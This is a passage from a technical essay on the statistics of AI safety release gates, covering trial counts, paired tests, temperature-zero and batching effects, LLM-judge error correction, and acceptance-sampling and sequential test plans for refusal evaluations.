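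Running three trials per case is a sensible design for a comparison, but it isn't very sensitive. With a standard error of 3.4 points, the observed failure rate would have to be about 7 points higher before a 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference that the test can usually detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

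Wang used millions of results from many models to measure how much two sources of error contribute in real comparisons. What Wang calls "prediction noise" comes from sampling different answers to the same question, and "data noise" comes from the choice of questions. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems that each model answered about 1,000 times per problem, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise.

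Averaging several answers can therefore make a comparison far more sensitive. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, the difference between two models' scores must be about 12 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per question. Either pairing or averaging many answers reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

The effect can be greater still for closely related models, as successive releases often are. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same version of a model, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. The error from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of the sampling error. With one answer per task, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors from zero, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging the answers from five consecutive saved versions of each model raised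 the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

Wang's data all come from tests of correct answers, mostly in maths and code, and Wang says the findings haven't been tested on other kinds of evaluation. The *RefusalBench* comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 gives some reason to doubt that they carry over. Where the newer version refused more, it did so on almost every trial, so nearly all the variation is between cases. If these prompts represent a larger population, the average rise of 16 points in the refusal rate has a standard error of about 3 points, which more trials per case couldn't reduce. A change in safety training may well switch a whole type of request from answered to refused, whereas a slightly better maths model tends to become a little more reliable on many problems. Before running extra trials, a developer should use its own safety cases to estimate the variance between cases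 and the variance between trials of the same case.

### Small paired tests

The formulas for paired differences rely on a bell curve, which may fit badly with 40 cases. Arawjo ran simulations for this range, from 15 to 100 items, with one pass or fail result per item from each system. For these data Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval. It uses $b$, the number of cases that only the old release passes, and $c$, the number that only the new one passes, and adds one imaginary case to each:

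$$\frac{b-c}{n+2}\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde b+\tilde c-(\tilde b-\tilde c)^2}{n+2}},\qquad \tilde b=\frac{b+1}{n+2},\quad \tilde c=\frac{c+1}{n+2}$$

The 95% version contained the true difference in 97.9% of simulated tests overall and in at least 91.7% in every scenario. The ordinary bootstrap contained it in 78.1% overall, and in only 88.6% even with 100 items. These averages include deliberately extreme scenarios. The bootstrap did better on samples from real benchmarks, reaching 93.5% with 50 items but only 83.0% with 15.

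For a p-value, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which also ignores the cases on which the releases agree. If the releases are equally safe, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. The test uses that assumption to calculate the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, but counts only half the probability of the exact split observed, which makes it less overcautious.

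Suppose each release answers the 40 cases once. If the new release fails five cases that the old one passed and passes none that the old one failed, the mid-p value is 0.03 and the Bonett–Price interval for the increase in the failure rate runs from 0.1 to 24 points. If the new release is worse on six cases and better on one, the net change is the same, but the mid-p value rises to 0.07 and the interval includes zero. Some disagreement is normal even when the model has not changed. In the refusal example, two single runs of the same model would disagree on about five of the 40 cases.

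These methods take one result per case, so a developer with three trials per case has to combine them. Reducing each case to a majority label would discard the occasional failures. It is better to calculate the difference between the two failure shares on each case and put an ordinary t-interval around the average difference. Arawjo didn't test shares in thirds, but the simulations included ratings from 1 to 5, which are similarly coarse. For these ratings, the t-interval contained the true difference 94.7% of the time, although only 74.0% in the worst scenario. The interval would probably do badly when nearly every difference is zero, as in a comparison of two very safe models.

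More cases helped a lot in Arawjo's demonstration with real data, which compared eight prompts for a small model that sorts customer support tickets. With 20 tickets, a developer who picked the highest-scoring prompt would miss the best one 43% of the time. After adjusting for all 28 comparisons between prompts, evalstats could rule out the worst prompt in 3% of samples of 20 tickets and in 97% of samples of 80. Ticket sorting isn't a safety task, and the gain depends on how much the prompts' true performance differs.

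### One bad case in a precise average

Extra cases can also uncover failures that a smaller suite misses. With the Beta(0.2, 1.8) distribution, one trial on each of 120 cases finds about 12 cases that can fail, while three trials on each of 40 cases find about eight. A developer searching for unknown weaknesses therefore has another reason to prefer more cases over more trials per case.

But adding cases also makes the pooled-rate rule more likely to miss a single bad case. A case that always fails adds 2.5 points to the average failure rate of a 40-case suite, but only 0.1 points to that of a 1,000-case suite. If the other 999 cases never fail, the developer can report a failure rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.1 points. That figure is correct and precise, but anyone who sends the one bad request gets a harmful answer every time.

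A paired comparison of averages has the same weakness. If a new release has as many failures as the old one, but all in a single case instead of scattered across many, the average difference can be exactly zero, and running more trials only makes the estimate of zero more precise.

A developer who reads the 40 per-case counts, and not only their average, will immediately see a case that scores 0/3. But a case that fails only some of the time can still score 3/3, and adding other cases to the suite doesn't make that less likely.

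## Do temperature zero or a more careful judge remove the problem?

Besides running more trials, testers can try to reduce noise by setting the temperature to 0, so that the software always picks the most likely token, or by making the judge more reliable. Temperature 0 makes results steadier, but testers are then measuring a different system from the one people use at temperature 1. A more reliable judge is worth having, but it can't reduce the model's own randomness, and some judging errors persist even when the judge scores the same response repeatedly.

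### What temperature 0 hides

Suppose that at temperature 1, 40% of answers to the scam email request start with "Sure" and provide the email, while the other 60% start with "I" and refuse. Each trial then has a 40% chance of failing, so all three pass in only 22% of tests. At temperature 0, every answer starts with "I", so the case scores 3/3 in every test, even though users at temperature 1 still get the email 40% of the time.

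Temperature 0 can also overstate the failure rate. If "Sure" has a 60% probability, the case fails every trial at temperature 0, although the deployed model refuses 40% of the time. In effect, temperature 0 rounds each case's failure probability to 0 or 1.

For the Beta(0.2, 1.8) distribution in the earlier examples, most of this rounding is downwards. Out of 40 cases, about nine fail between 10% and 50% of the time, and all nine would show no failures at temperature 0. About two cases fail more than half the time and would always fail at temperature 0. The average failure rate drops from 10% to about 5%. Real responses depend on more than one token, so the rounding is less exact, but Angell and colleagues found the same pattern for Llama 3.1 8B: far fewer requests failed under greedy decoding than under repeated sampling.

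Testing at temperature 0 suits a product that runs at temperature 0. But *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) reports that developers routinely raise the temperature in deployment, for example to reduce repetition, while safety evaluations usually treat it as a fixed implementation detail.

Some evidence suggests that temperature matters little. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise by several countries' AI safety institutes, in which the Korean institute tested an AI agent at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, with five runs at each. The institute found no significant difference in the average pass rate, and Broadwater's averages also changed little for most models. But the average can stay the same while individual cases change, because cases that round up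 to 1 can offset cases that round down to 0. A developer who wants only the average may therefore lose little by testing at temperature 0, but one who wants to know whether any case is bad could miss most of the bad ones.

### Why lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce variance

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance, unless the tester wants to study the model at the new temperature. In his example, a model answers true/false questions with a single token. Its success probabilities at temperature 1 are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the between-case variance is 1/12.

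At temperature 0, the model always gets a question right if its success probability was above 1/2 and always gets it wrong otherwise. The within-case variance disappears. But half the questions now have a success rate of 1 and the other half a rate of 0, so the between-case variance is:

$$\tfrac12\times\left(1-\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac14$$

That is three times the original 1/12. With one answer per question, the total variance at temperature 1 was already 1/4, so switching to temperature 0 doesn't reduce it. Collecting three answers per question reduces the variance to 5/36 at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 it stays at 1/4 however many answers the tester collects.

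In this example the average success rate is 1/2 at both temperatures. In Miller's second example, the success probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. Lowering the temperature to 0 then raises the average from 2/3 to 3/4 and makes the between-case variance about five times as large, from 1/27 to 3/16. With one answer per question, the total variance falls slightly, from 2/9 to 3/16, but the estimate is centred on 3/4 instead of the temperature 1 average of 2/3. With two or more answers per question, the estimate is also less precise than at temperature 1.

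In the refusal example, testing at temperature 0 gives an estimate centred on 5%, although the deployed model fails 10% of the time. The practice is still tempting because one trial on each of the 40 cases gives a standard error of 3.5 points, the same as three trials each at temperature 1, with a third of the responses.

### Why temperature 0 isn't fully repeatable

Even at temperature 0, which removes the random draw, identical requests often get different responses on real servers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces most of the variation to how servers group requests.

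Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result:

$$(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}=0\qquad 0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})=0.1$$

To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. When the batch size changes, the kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics processor) may add numbers in a different order, which can change the result. An identical batch gives an identical result, but the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which testers usually can't see or control.

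The rounding differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they can change the chosen token when the two highest scores are nearly equal. If "I" is nine times as likely as "Sure", rounding won't change which one is chosen, but it might if both are close to 50%. Once one token changes, the rest of the response can change too. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) demonstrates this with one prompt to Qwen3-8B. From the 58th token onwards, the response in a batch of eight differed from the one the model gave when the prompt was run alone. Three larger batches produced no difference. The test shows that batching can change a response, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

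Number formats and hardware also affect reproducibility. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size under greedy decoding. Results were almost perfectly reproducible with 32-bit numbers but varied substantially with BF16, a 16-bit format.

Batch-invariant kernels solve the batching problem by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A forum summary of Thinking Machines Lab's work, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that 1,000 runs at temperature 0 gave 80 different responses with ordinary kernels and only one with batch-invariant kernels. The batch-invariant kernels were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a timing test.

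Fixing the random seed doesn't make a test repeatable on its own because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, a seed controls only the sampling. Combining a fixed seed with batch-invariant kernels could make a test repeatable even at temperature 1. That would help find software faults, but repeating the same draw gives no more information about the failure probability.

### Can batching change a refusal?

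*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared responses to the same prompts under different batch conditions, all at temperature 0. The first experiment covered three small models and 31,410 scored results. An automatic scorer's labels changed on 0.51% of safety items, compared with 0.14% of ordinary knowledge and reasoning items.

A reviewer read 63 candidate changes and found that 17 were real changes in behaviour. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. This correction lowers the overall rate to about 0.16%, although it depends on one person's judgement.

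In a larger experiment, rates ranged from 0% to 2.39% across 15 models, and safety answers did not generally change more often than other answers. Those figures come from automatic scoring, so they may include many false changes as well. Models whose wording changed more under batching also tended to have more changes in their safety labels, with a correlation of 0.91, so a developer can screen for the problem by comparing texts, without a judge.

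To test the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 of the candidate items from the first experiment. Standard kernels changed 22 labels, while batch-invariant kernels changed no labels and no words in the responses. This is strong evidence that batching caused the changes on that system, but the test covered only models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on one kind of server.

For a three-trial gate, the effect is small. If 0.16% of answers change, a suite of 40 cases has about a 6% chance of any change between two runs. Larsen's flip rates at temperature 0 were much higher, but they cover five runs and three labels, and include the judge's inconsistency. The better reason to avoid temperature 0 is that it rounds pass rates. Even with perfectly repeatable arithmetic, a case that fails 40% of the time in deployment would score 3/3 in every test.

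### A judge that changes its mind

The judge is often a language model too, so its labels can vary for the same reasons. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, an open-source evaluation program from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program called its judge without setting a temperature or seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1. Over 20 identical runs, the judge's pass or fail labels for some borderline items disagreed up to about 50% of the time, the rate expected if the labels were assigned at random.

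Setting the judge's temperature to 0 helped but didn't solve the problem. Tamba made 690 calls across two providers, and one or two of seven borderline items still changed label, even when the settings allowed only the single most likely token. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support a temperature setting, so this remedy isn't available on some newer models.

Seven items chosen because they are borderline can't show how common such items are. But even one can make a strict gate unreliable. If the judge is equally likely to pass or fail one of the 120 responses, and always passes the other 119, the all-pass rule releases the model half the time, even if the model gives exactly the same responses in every test.

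Lowering the judge's temperature is less objectionable than lowering the model's, because users never interact with the judge. But a response that the judge would fail 40% of the time at temperature 1 may always pass at temperature 0, and the tester never learns that it was borderline. Having the judge score the response several times at temperature 1 would reveal the disagreement, and a person could then review the response. Tamba recommends that evaluation programs report disagreement among the judge's verdicts alongside the scores.

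### Noise and bias in the judge

Judge errors can distort a failure rate even when the tester runs an unlimited number of trials. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of passes as failures. If the model truly fails 1% of the time, the share of responses that the judge flags is:

$$0.01\times0.90+0.99\times0.02=0.0288$$

The measured failure rate is therefore 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. More trials only bring the measurement closer to 2.9%. The 2% error matters so much because passes are 99 times as common as failures.

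| True failure rate | Share of responses flagged | Share of flags that are real failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 31% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 70% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 83% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 92% |

The same judge overstates low failure rates and slightly understates high ones. It also makes the all-pass rule almost useless because, if its errors are independent, it has a 91% chance of flagging at least one of 120 safe responses.

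Repeated judging helps if the judge's errors are random, but not if the judge makes the same errors every time. A noisy judge might have a 2% chance of flagging any safe response and a 10% chance of missing any failure on each reading. Taking the majority of three independent readings of each response cuts these error rates to 0.1% and 2.8%, and the measured failure rate falls from 2.9% to 1.1%. A biased judge might instead flag the same 2% of safe responses every time, perhaps because they discuss the danger in detail before refusing, and always miss the same tenth of the failures. The measured rate then stays at 2.9% however many times the judge reads each response. A tester who has only one reading of each response can't tell which kind of judge they have.

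A consistent judge can be badly biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature 0 on about 541,000 judgements, most of them choices between two answers. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had test-retest reliability above 0.95, so they nearly always repeated their verdicts, yet both clearly favoured answers in one position. Qwen chose that position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would choose each position about equally often.

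*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found a similar problem with 12 models that graded student essays. Two judges could agree equally well with human graders about which essays were better, yet differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 in the scores they gave. Repeated grading made each judge's scores more stable but no more accurate. This is especially a problem for a release gate with a fixed threshold, which can block a model under a strict judge but release the same model under a lenient one.

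*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concerns refusals, unlike the previous two studies. It compared four safety judges with human labels of responses to attacks that try to make models break their rules. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. Neither changing the threshold nor averaging several judges fixed this. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

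These results probably exaggerate the errors in an ordinary refusal test, because people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This leaves out most of the plain refusals that are easy to recognise. The study is better evidence about difficult responses, and it shows that agreement between judges is a poor substitute for checking the judges against human labels.

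### Checking the judge against people

Human checks can find the consistent errors that repeated judging misses. In the running example, with 120 responses and a true failure rate of 1%, the judge flags three or four responses on average, and only about one of those flags is right. A person can quickly read all the flagged responses and remove the false flags.

The judge's missed failures are harder to find because they are mixed in with many passes. Out of 10,000 responses, this judge would flag 288 and miss ten real failures among the 9,712 it leaves unflagged. A random sample of 100 unflagged responses has about a 10% chance of including any of those ten. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that the judge catches most failures, although sampling can still expose a judge that often passes harmful content.

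A more efficient check is to give the judge known failures, such as confirmed harmful responses from earlier tests. If it catches 90 out of 100, the exact 95% interval for the share it catches is 82% to 95%. Those failures should resemble the ones the new model would produce, since a judge may catch a plainly stated recipe but miss one hidden in a story. With only 120 responses, a person can also read every one and use the judge as a second opinion. People make mistakes too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reviewed 90 labels from hired workers and agreed with 95% of them.

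For larger tests, a statistical correction can remove the average effect of known judge errors. If the judge flags a share $m$ of all responses, catches a share $s$ of failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of passes, the estimated failure rate is:

$$\hat p=\frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, this gives $(0.0288-0.02)/(0.90-0.02)$, or 1%, which is the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Lee and colleagues estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. Their confidence interval includes the uncertainty in those error rates as well as the sampling error of the test.

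That uncertainty is large when failures are rare. If the judge really flags 1% of passes rather than 2%, the corrected failure rate is 2.1% instead of 1%. If it flags 3%, the formula gives a negative number, which the tester would report as zero. Measuring a 2% false-flag rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 human-checked passes. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, then collecting more labels of whichever kind would narrow the interval most. For a model that rarely fails, nearly all the extra labels should go to passes.

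The correction is of little use for a gate with 120 responses, because a single extra flag changes the corrected failure rate by almost a full percentage point. It also applies only to the average and can't show which flags were wrong, so it can't correct results under the all-pass or majority rule.

A developer also can't reuse a judge's error rates measured on another model's responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the same judge was right about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and about 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and lets them differ between groups of responses, but it still needs reliable information about those errors.

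The judge can also change. In Sunkavalli's study, all five changes of judge version shifted the scores, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts. A developer can similarly rerun the judge on a fixed set of human-labelled responses before each release. If the judge has changed since the last release, the new judge should also relabel that release's saved responses. Otherwise, a stricter judge could make the new model look less safe than the last one.

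## How many trials would a trustworthy gate need?

Even with a perfect judge, a gate needs enough trials to catch bad cases and a rule that lets good ones through. If each case has to meet the standard, the gate needs dozens or hundreds of trials per case. The exact number depends on a few choices the developer has to make before testing.

### What to fix before counting trials

The developer needs to choose whether the standard applies to each case, each category of cases (such as fraud or weapons), or the average over the whole suite. As with any OC curve, the developer also needs to set a failure rate that should pass, a higher one that should fail, and a tolerated chance of error at each.

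Factories make the same choices when they inspect goods in batches, or lots. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, calls the defect rate that should pass the "acceptable quality level" and the rate that should fail the "lot tolerance percent defective." The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a lot at the first rate, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a lot at the second. For a language model, these are the risks of a false block and a false release. NIST gives 1% to 20% as the typical range for both. The plans below are designed for 5% on each unless another figure is given.

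A formula for estimating a score can't replace these choices. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, suggest choosing the sample size from the expected score $\hat m$ and the desired margin of error $\epsilon$:

$$n=\frac{z^2\,\hat m(1-\hat m)}{\epsilon^2}$$

With $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, an expected score of 80% and a margin of 5 points, the formula gives about 246 samples. But if the developer expects a case to fail 1% of the time, the same margin requires only 16 trials. If the case really fails 10% of the time, all 16 will pass in 19% of tests. The formula relies on the developer's guess about the failure rate, which is what a gate has to check.

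### Plans that allow no failures

The simplest plan runs $n$ trials of a case and passes it only if none fails. A case with failure probability $p$ passes with probability $(1-p)^n$. To keep that at or below 5%, the developer needs:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln(0.05)$ is about $-3$, so $n$ is roughly $3/p$. Solving for $p$ instead gives the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented in a 1983 medical paper. If none of $n$ trials fails, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$.

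| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 30 |
| 5% | 59 | 60 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 |

After three clean trials, the approximation gives a useless upper limit of 100% on the failure rate. The exact limit is 63%, so the trials rule out only failure rates higher than that.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper limits for the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. They thought it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation based on one such series.

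The limit applies to the failure rate, not to the number of failures in the next batch. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) point out that people have wrongly treated three as a reasonable upper limit for a future count of failures. If a case fails 5% of the time, 59 new trials will produce more than three failures about a third of the time.

A Bayesian analysis could require fewer trials. Under the Beta(0.2, 1.8) prior from the earlier examples, nine clean trials bring the probability that a case fails more than 10% of the time below 5%, whereas the table requires 29. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, favour informative priors for events that haven't yet occurred, and warn that cautious upper limits can cause problems when used in further calculations. That is a good reason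 not to treat the 5% limit as an estimate of the failure rate. For a gate, however, 29 trials is the safer requirement, because its error rate holds even for a disguised request that behaves differently from the cases used to set the prior.

A zero-failure plan blocks many good models. A case that fails 1% of the time, a fifth of the limit, has a 45% chance of failing the 59-trial test. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would have to fail less than once in about 1,150 responses. Whatever the limit, a case with a failure rate one-tenth of the limit still has about a one in four chance of failing the test.

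### Allowing a few failures

Factories solve this problem by inspecting more items and tolerating a few defects. If the plan allows up to $c$ failures in $n$ trials, a case passes with probability:

$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{d=0}^{c}\binom{n}{d}p^d(1-p)^{n-d}$$

The probability of passing the gate must be at least 95% at the failure rate that should pass and at most 5% at the failure rate that should fail. As NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* explains, no formula solves these two conditions directly, but a short computer search finds $n$ and $c$. The table shows the search for a gate that should pass a failure rate of 1% and block one of 5%.

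| Trials | Failures allowed | Blocks a case that fails 1% of the time | Passes a case that fails 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 45% | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 24% | 5.0% |
| 124 | 2 | 13% | 5.0% |
| 153 | 3 | 7% | 4.9% |
| 181 | 4 | 4% | 4.9% |

The last plan, with 181 trials and at most four failures, is the smallest that keeps both errors within 5%. It takes about three times as many trials as the zero-failure plan, and nearly all the benefit is that it wrongly rejects fewer good models.

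Allowing failures without adding enough trials makes a gate too lenient. NIST's example plan, which allows three failures in 52 trials, accepts 99.8% of lots with 1% defective items, but also 73.9% of lots with 5%. It would be a bad plan for a developer who can't tolerate a 5% failure rate, though it may suit some buyers.

A gate needs far fewer trials when the two failure rates are further apart. To separate 1% from 10%, as in the running example, 61 trials are enough if the gate allows at most two failures. It would wrongly block a system with a 1% failure rate 2.3% of the time and wrongly pass one with a 10% failure rate 4.9% of the time.

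### What forty cases cost

The number of trials a suite needs depends mostly on the unit of analysis. The table is for 40 cases and a plan that allows no failures and must rule out a 5% failure rate.

| What must fail less than 5% of the time | Trials per case | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the 40 cases | 2 | 80 |
| The average of each of eight categories, with five cases each | 12 | 480 |
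| Each case | 59 | 2,360 |
| Each case, with at most a 5% chance of any wrong clearance | 131 | 5,240 |

A group average needs fewer trials per case because it pools the trials from every case in the group, but it can hide a bad case. If one of the five cases in a category fails 10% of the time and the others never fail, all 60 responses pass in 28% of tests.

The last two rows differ in how the developer uses the results. If the gate releases the model only when all 40 cases pass, 59 trials per case are enough. With that many trials, a single case that fails 5% of the time blocks the model in 95% of tests, and further bad cases make a block more likely.

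If the developer instead clears each clean case separately and sends only the others for repair, every bad case has its own chance of being cleared by luck. With ten cases that each fail 5% of the time, the chance that at least one gets through is 39%. The Bonferroni correction, used earlier to limit false alarms, can also limit wrong clearances. If each of the 40 cases has at most a 0.125% chance of a wrong clearance, the chance of any wrong clearance is at most 5%, whether or not the cases are related. Each case then needs $\ln(0.00125)/\ln(0.95)$ trials, which rounds up to 131.

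Zero-failure plans become almost impossible to pass at this scale. With 2,360 responses and no failures allowed, a model has to fail less than once in about 46,000 responses to have a 95% chance of release. The plan that allows four failures in 181 trials is also too strict. A case where the model fails 1% of the time has only a 4% chance of exceeding that limit, but the gate blocks a model with 40 such cases 77% of the time.

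To release that model about 95% of the time and still block a case that fails 5% of the time, the developer needs to run 311 trials per case, allowing at most nine failures in each. That requires 12,440 responses in total. If the failure rate to catch is 10%, the developer needs 103 trials per case, allowing at most five failures, for a total of 4,120 responses.

### Detecting a rise between releases

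Comparing two releases requires a different calculation because both failure rates are uncertain. The sample-size formula for comparing two cases also works here if each release gets $n$ independent trials and the test has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Rise in the failure rate | Trials per release for an 80% chance of detection | For a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 325 |
| 5% to 10% | 430 | 715 |
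| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 3,800 |

All three rises double the failure rate, but the last takes more than ten times as many trials to detect as the first. Random variation in the measured rate shrinks as failures become rarer, but the difference to detect shrinks faster. With 120 independent trials per release, the test reliably detects a rise from 10% only if the new rate is about 23% or higher.

The usual target of 80% power may be too low for a safety gate, because the test would miss one such rise in five. A developer who treats "no significant increase" as permission to release should plan for 95%.

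These numbers are only a guide when the trials repeat a small set of cases, because repeating a case adds less information about other requests than a new case would, and pairing the cases removes some of the noise. Rudd and colleagues recommend running an evaluation ten or more times on fixed inputs to establish a baseline, then checking whether a change moves the score outside the baseline's normal variation. With 40 cases, ten runs give 400 responses. If only those 40 requests matter, 400 responses are enough to detect a rise from 10% to 20%, but far too few to detect one from 1% to 2%.

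Rudd and colleagues also warn that variation can depend on the time of day. Tests run only in the evening, when traffic is low, can miss problems that appear under heavier load. Both releases therefore need trials spread over similar conditions.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

A fixed plan runs every trial, even after the answer is obvious. If a case fails five of its first ten trials, the other 171 are unnecessary. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s for factory inspection, evaluates the evidence after every trial and ends testing once that evidence is strong enough to decide.

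To separate failure rates of 1% and 5%, the tester tracks how much more likely the results would be at 5% than at 1%. Each failure is five times as likely at 5%, so it multiplies the ratio by 5. Each pass is slightly less likely at 5%, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. After $f$ failures and $s$ passes, the ratio is:

$$\Lambda=5^f\left(\frac{0.95}{0.99}\right)^s$$

The permitted error rates set the stopping points. With 5% for each, the case fails the test once the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, and passes once it falls to 1/19. Auburn University's *Sequential Acceptance Testing* counts the tester's ability to choose both error rates in advance as an advantage of this method.

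A case with no failures passes after 72 trials. That is 13 more than the zero-failure plan requires, but here one failure doesn't end the test. One failure raises the number of passing trials needed to 111, and a second raises it to 150. The test blocks the case if the second failure comes within the first eight trials, or the third within the first 48.

The stopping points are approximate, because a failure can push the ratio well past 19. An exact calculation shows that the test passes a case with a 5% failure rate 5.0% of the time and blocks one with a 1% rate only 2.9% of the time. The test saves a large share of the 181 trials that the fixed plan needs.

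| True failure rate | Average number of trials |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 75 |
| 1% | 113 |
| 2.5% | about 160 |
| 5% | 79 |

No other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average when the true rate is one of the two chosen rates. When the true rate lies between them, however, the ratio can drift for a long time, and some runs take more than 181 trials. The developer should therefore set a maximum in advance and block any case still undecided at that point. This adds a few false blocks but no false releases.

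Tolerating more false releases shortens the test. Accendo Reliability, a website for engineers, uses the same two failure rates but allows a 10% chance of passing a bad lot. A clean case then needs only 55 trials.

Bhardwaj applies Wald's sequential test to AI agents. In one example, an agent should succeed 90% of the time and the test should catch a drop to 80%. Bhardwaj puts the fixed plan at about 109 trials, and the sequential test at an average of 52 for an agent that meets the standard and 34 for one that has dropped to 80%. Wald's standard approximation gives 54 in both cases, so the first average is close but the second looks too low. Stopping early would still save about half the trials.

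Sequential testing saves even more with 40 cases, where false blocks must be very rare in each case. If each case may cause a false block only 0.125% of the time, a case with no failures passes after 73 trials, and a case that fails 1% of the time takes about 120 on average. The whole suite takes roughly 4,900 responses, compared with 12,440 under the fixed plan. The disadvantages, which NIST notes for sequential plans in general, are added complexity and not knowing in advance how much testing each day will require.

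### Why three trials make a poor first stage

A popular shortcut is to run every case three times and give more trials only to the cases that fail, which saves trials. But a case that fails 10% of the time passes all three initial trials 73% of the time, and is then not tested again. Even with 1,000 trials per case in the second stage, the gate would still miss this case at least 73% of the time.

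Retesting failures helps good models, because extra trials can show that a failure was rare, but it can't reduce false releases below the level the first stage sets. A case with no failures in the first stage passes without being retested, so that stage needs enough trials to serve as a zero-failure plan on its own. For a 10% limit, that means at least 29 trials.

Factories' double sampling plans meet this requirement. If the first sample doesn't settle whether to accept or reject, the inspector takes a second and judges both together. For example, a developer could run 35 trials, pass a case with no failures and block one with three or more. A case with one or two failures gets 35 more trials and passes if it has no more than two failures across all 70. Under this plan, a case that fails 10% of the time has a 4.2% chance of passing, and one that fails 1% of the time has a 3.0% chance of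 being blocked. The plan averages about 45 trials at either failure rate, compared with 61 for the fixed plan.

Kher and colleagues also use earlier results to choose which of their 100 harmful prompts to sample next, but their method can return to a prompt even if the model refused it in every early trial. They gave each prompt a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which reflects a weak expectation that the model will nearly always refuse or nearly always answer. After three refusals, the estimated failure rate is still 12.5%, and the estimate is uncertain enough to make the prompt worth sampling again. However, the procedure is designed to estimate behaviour with fewer samples, so a developer who used it as a gate would have to calculate its error rates separately.

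### A gate for the running example

Some cases need more trials than others. Larsen recommends more than the minimum of three trials for high-stakes decisions, but doesn't say how many more. One way to decide is to sort the cases by how much harm a single failure could do.

Suppose eight of the 40 requests are severe, such as those for working instructions for a weapon, and the other 32 are ordinary, such as the scam email. For a severe case, the developer accepts no confirmed failure and wants to rule out a failure rate of 1%. For an ordinary case, the developer tolerates a rate of 1% and wants to catch one of 10%. The gate then works as follows:

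| | 8 severe cases | 32 ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 299 trials each | 35 trials each |
| Passes at once | no failures | no failures |
| After a failure | the gate blocks the model | 85 more trials of that case |
| Final limit | no failures in 299 | at most 5 failures in 120 |
| Total responses | 2,392 | 1,120 to 3,840 |

The first stage for ordinary cases has 35 trials instead of 29 because both stages can let a bad case through. A case that fails 10% of the time has a 2.5% chance of passing the first stage and a further 1.3% chance of passing after the second. Because the gate releases the model only if every case passes, the limit of five failures has to be high enough that 32 acceptable cases together rarely cause a false block.

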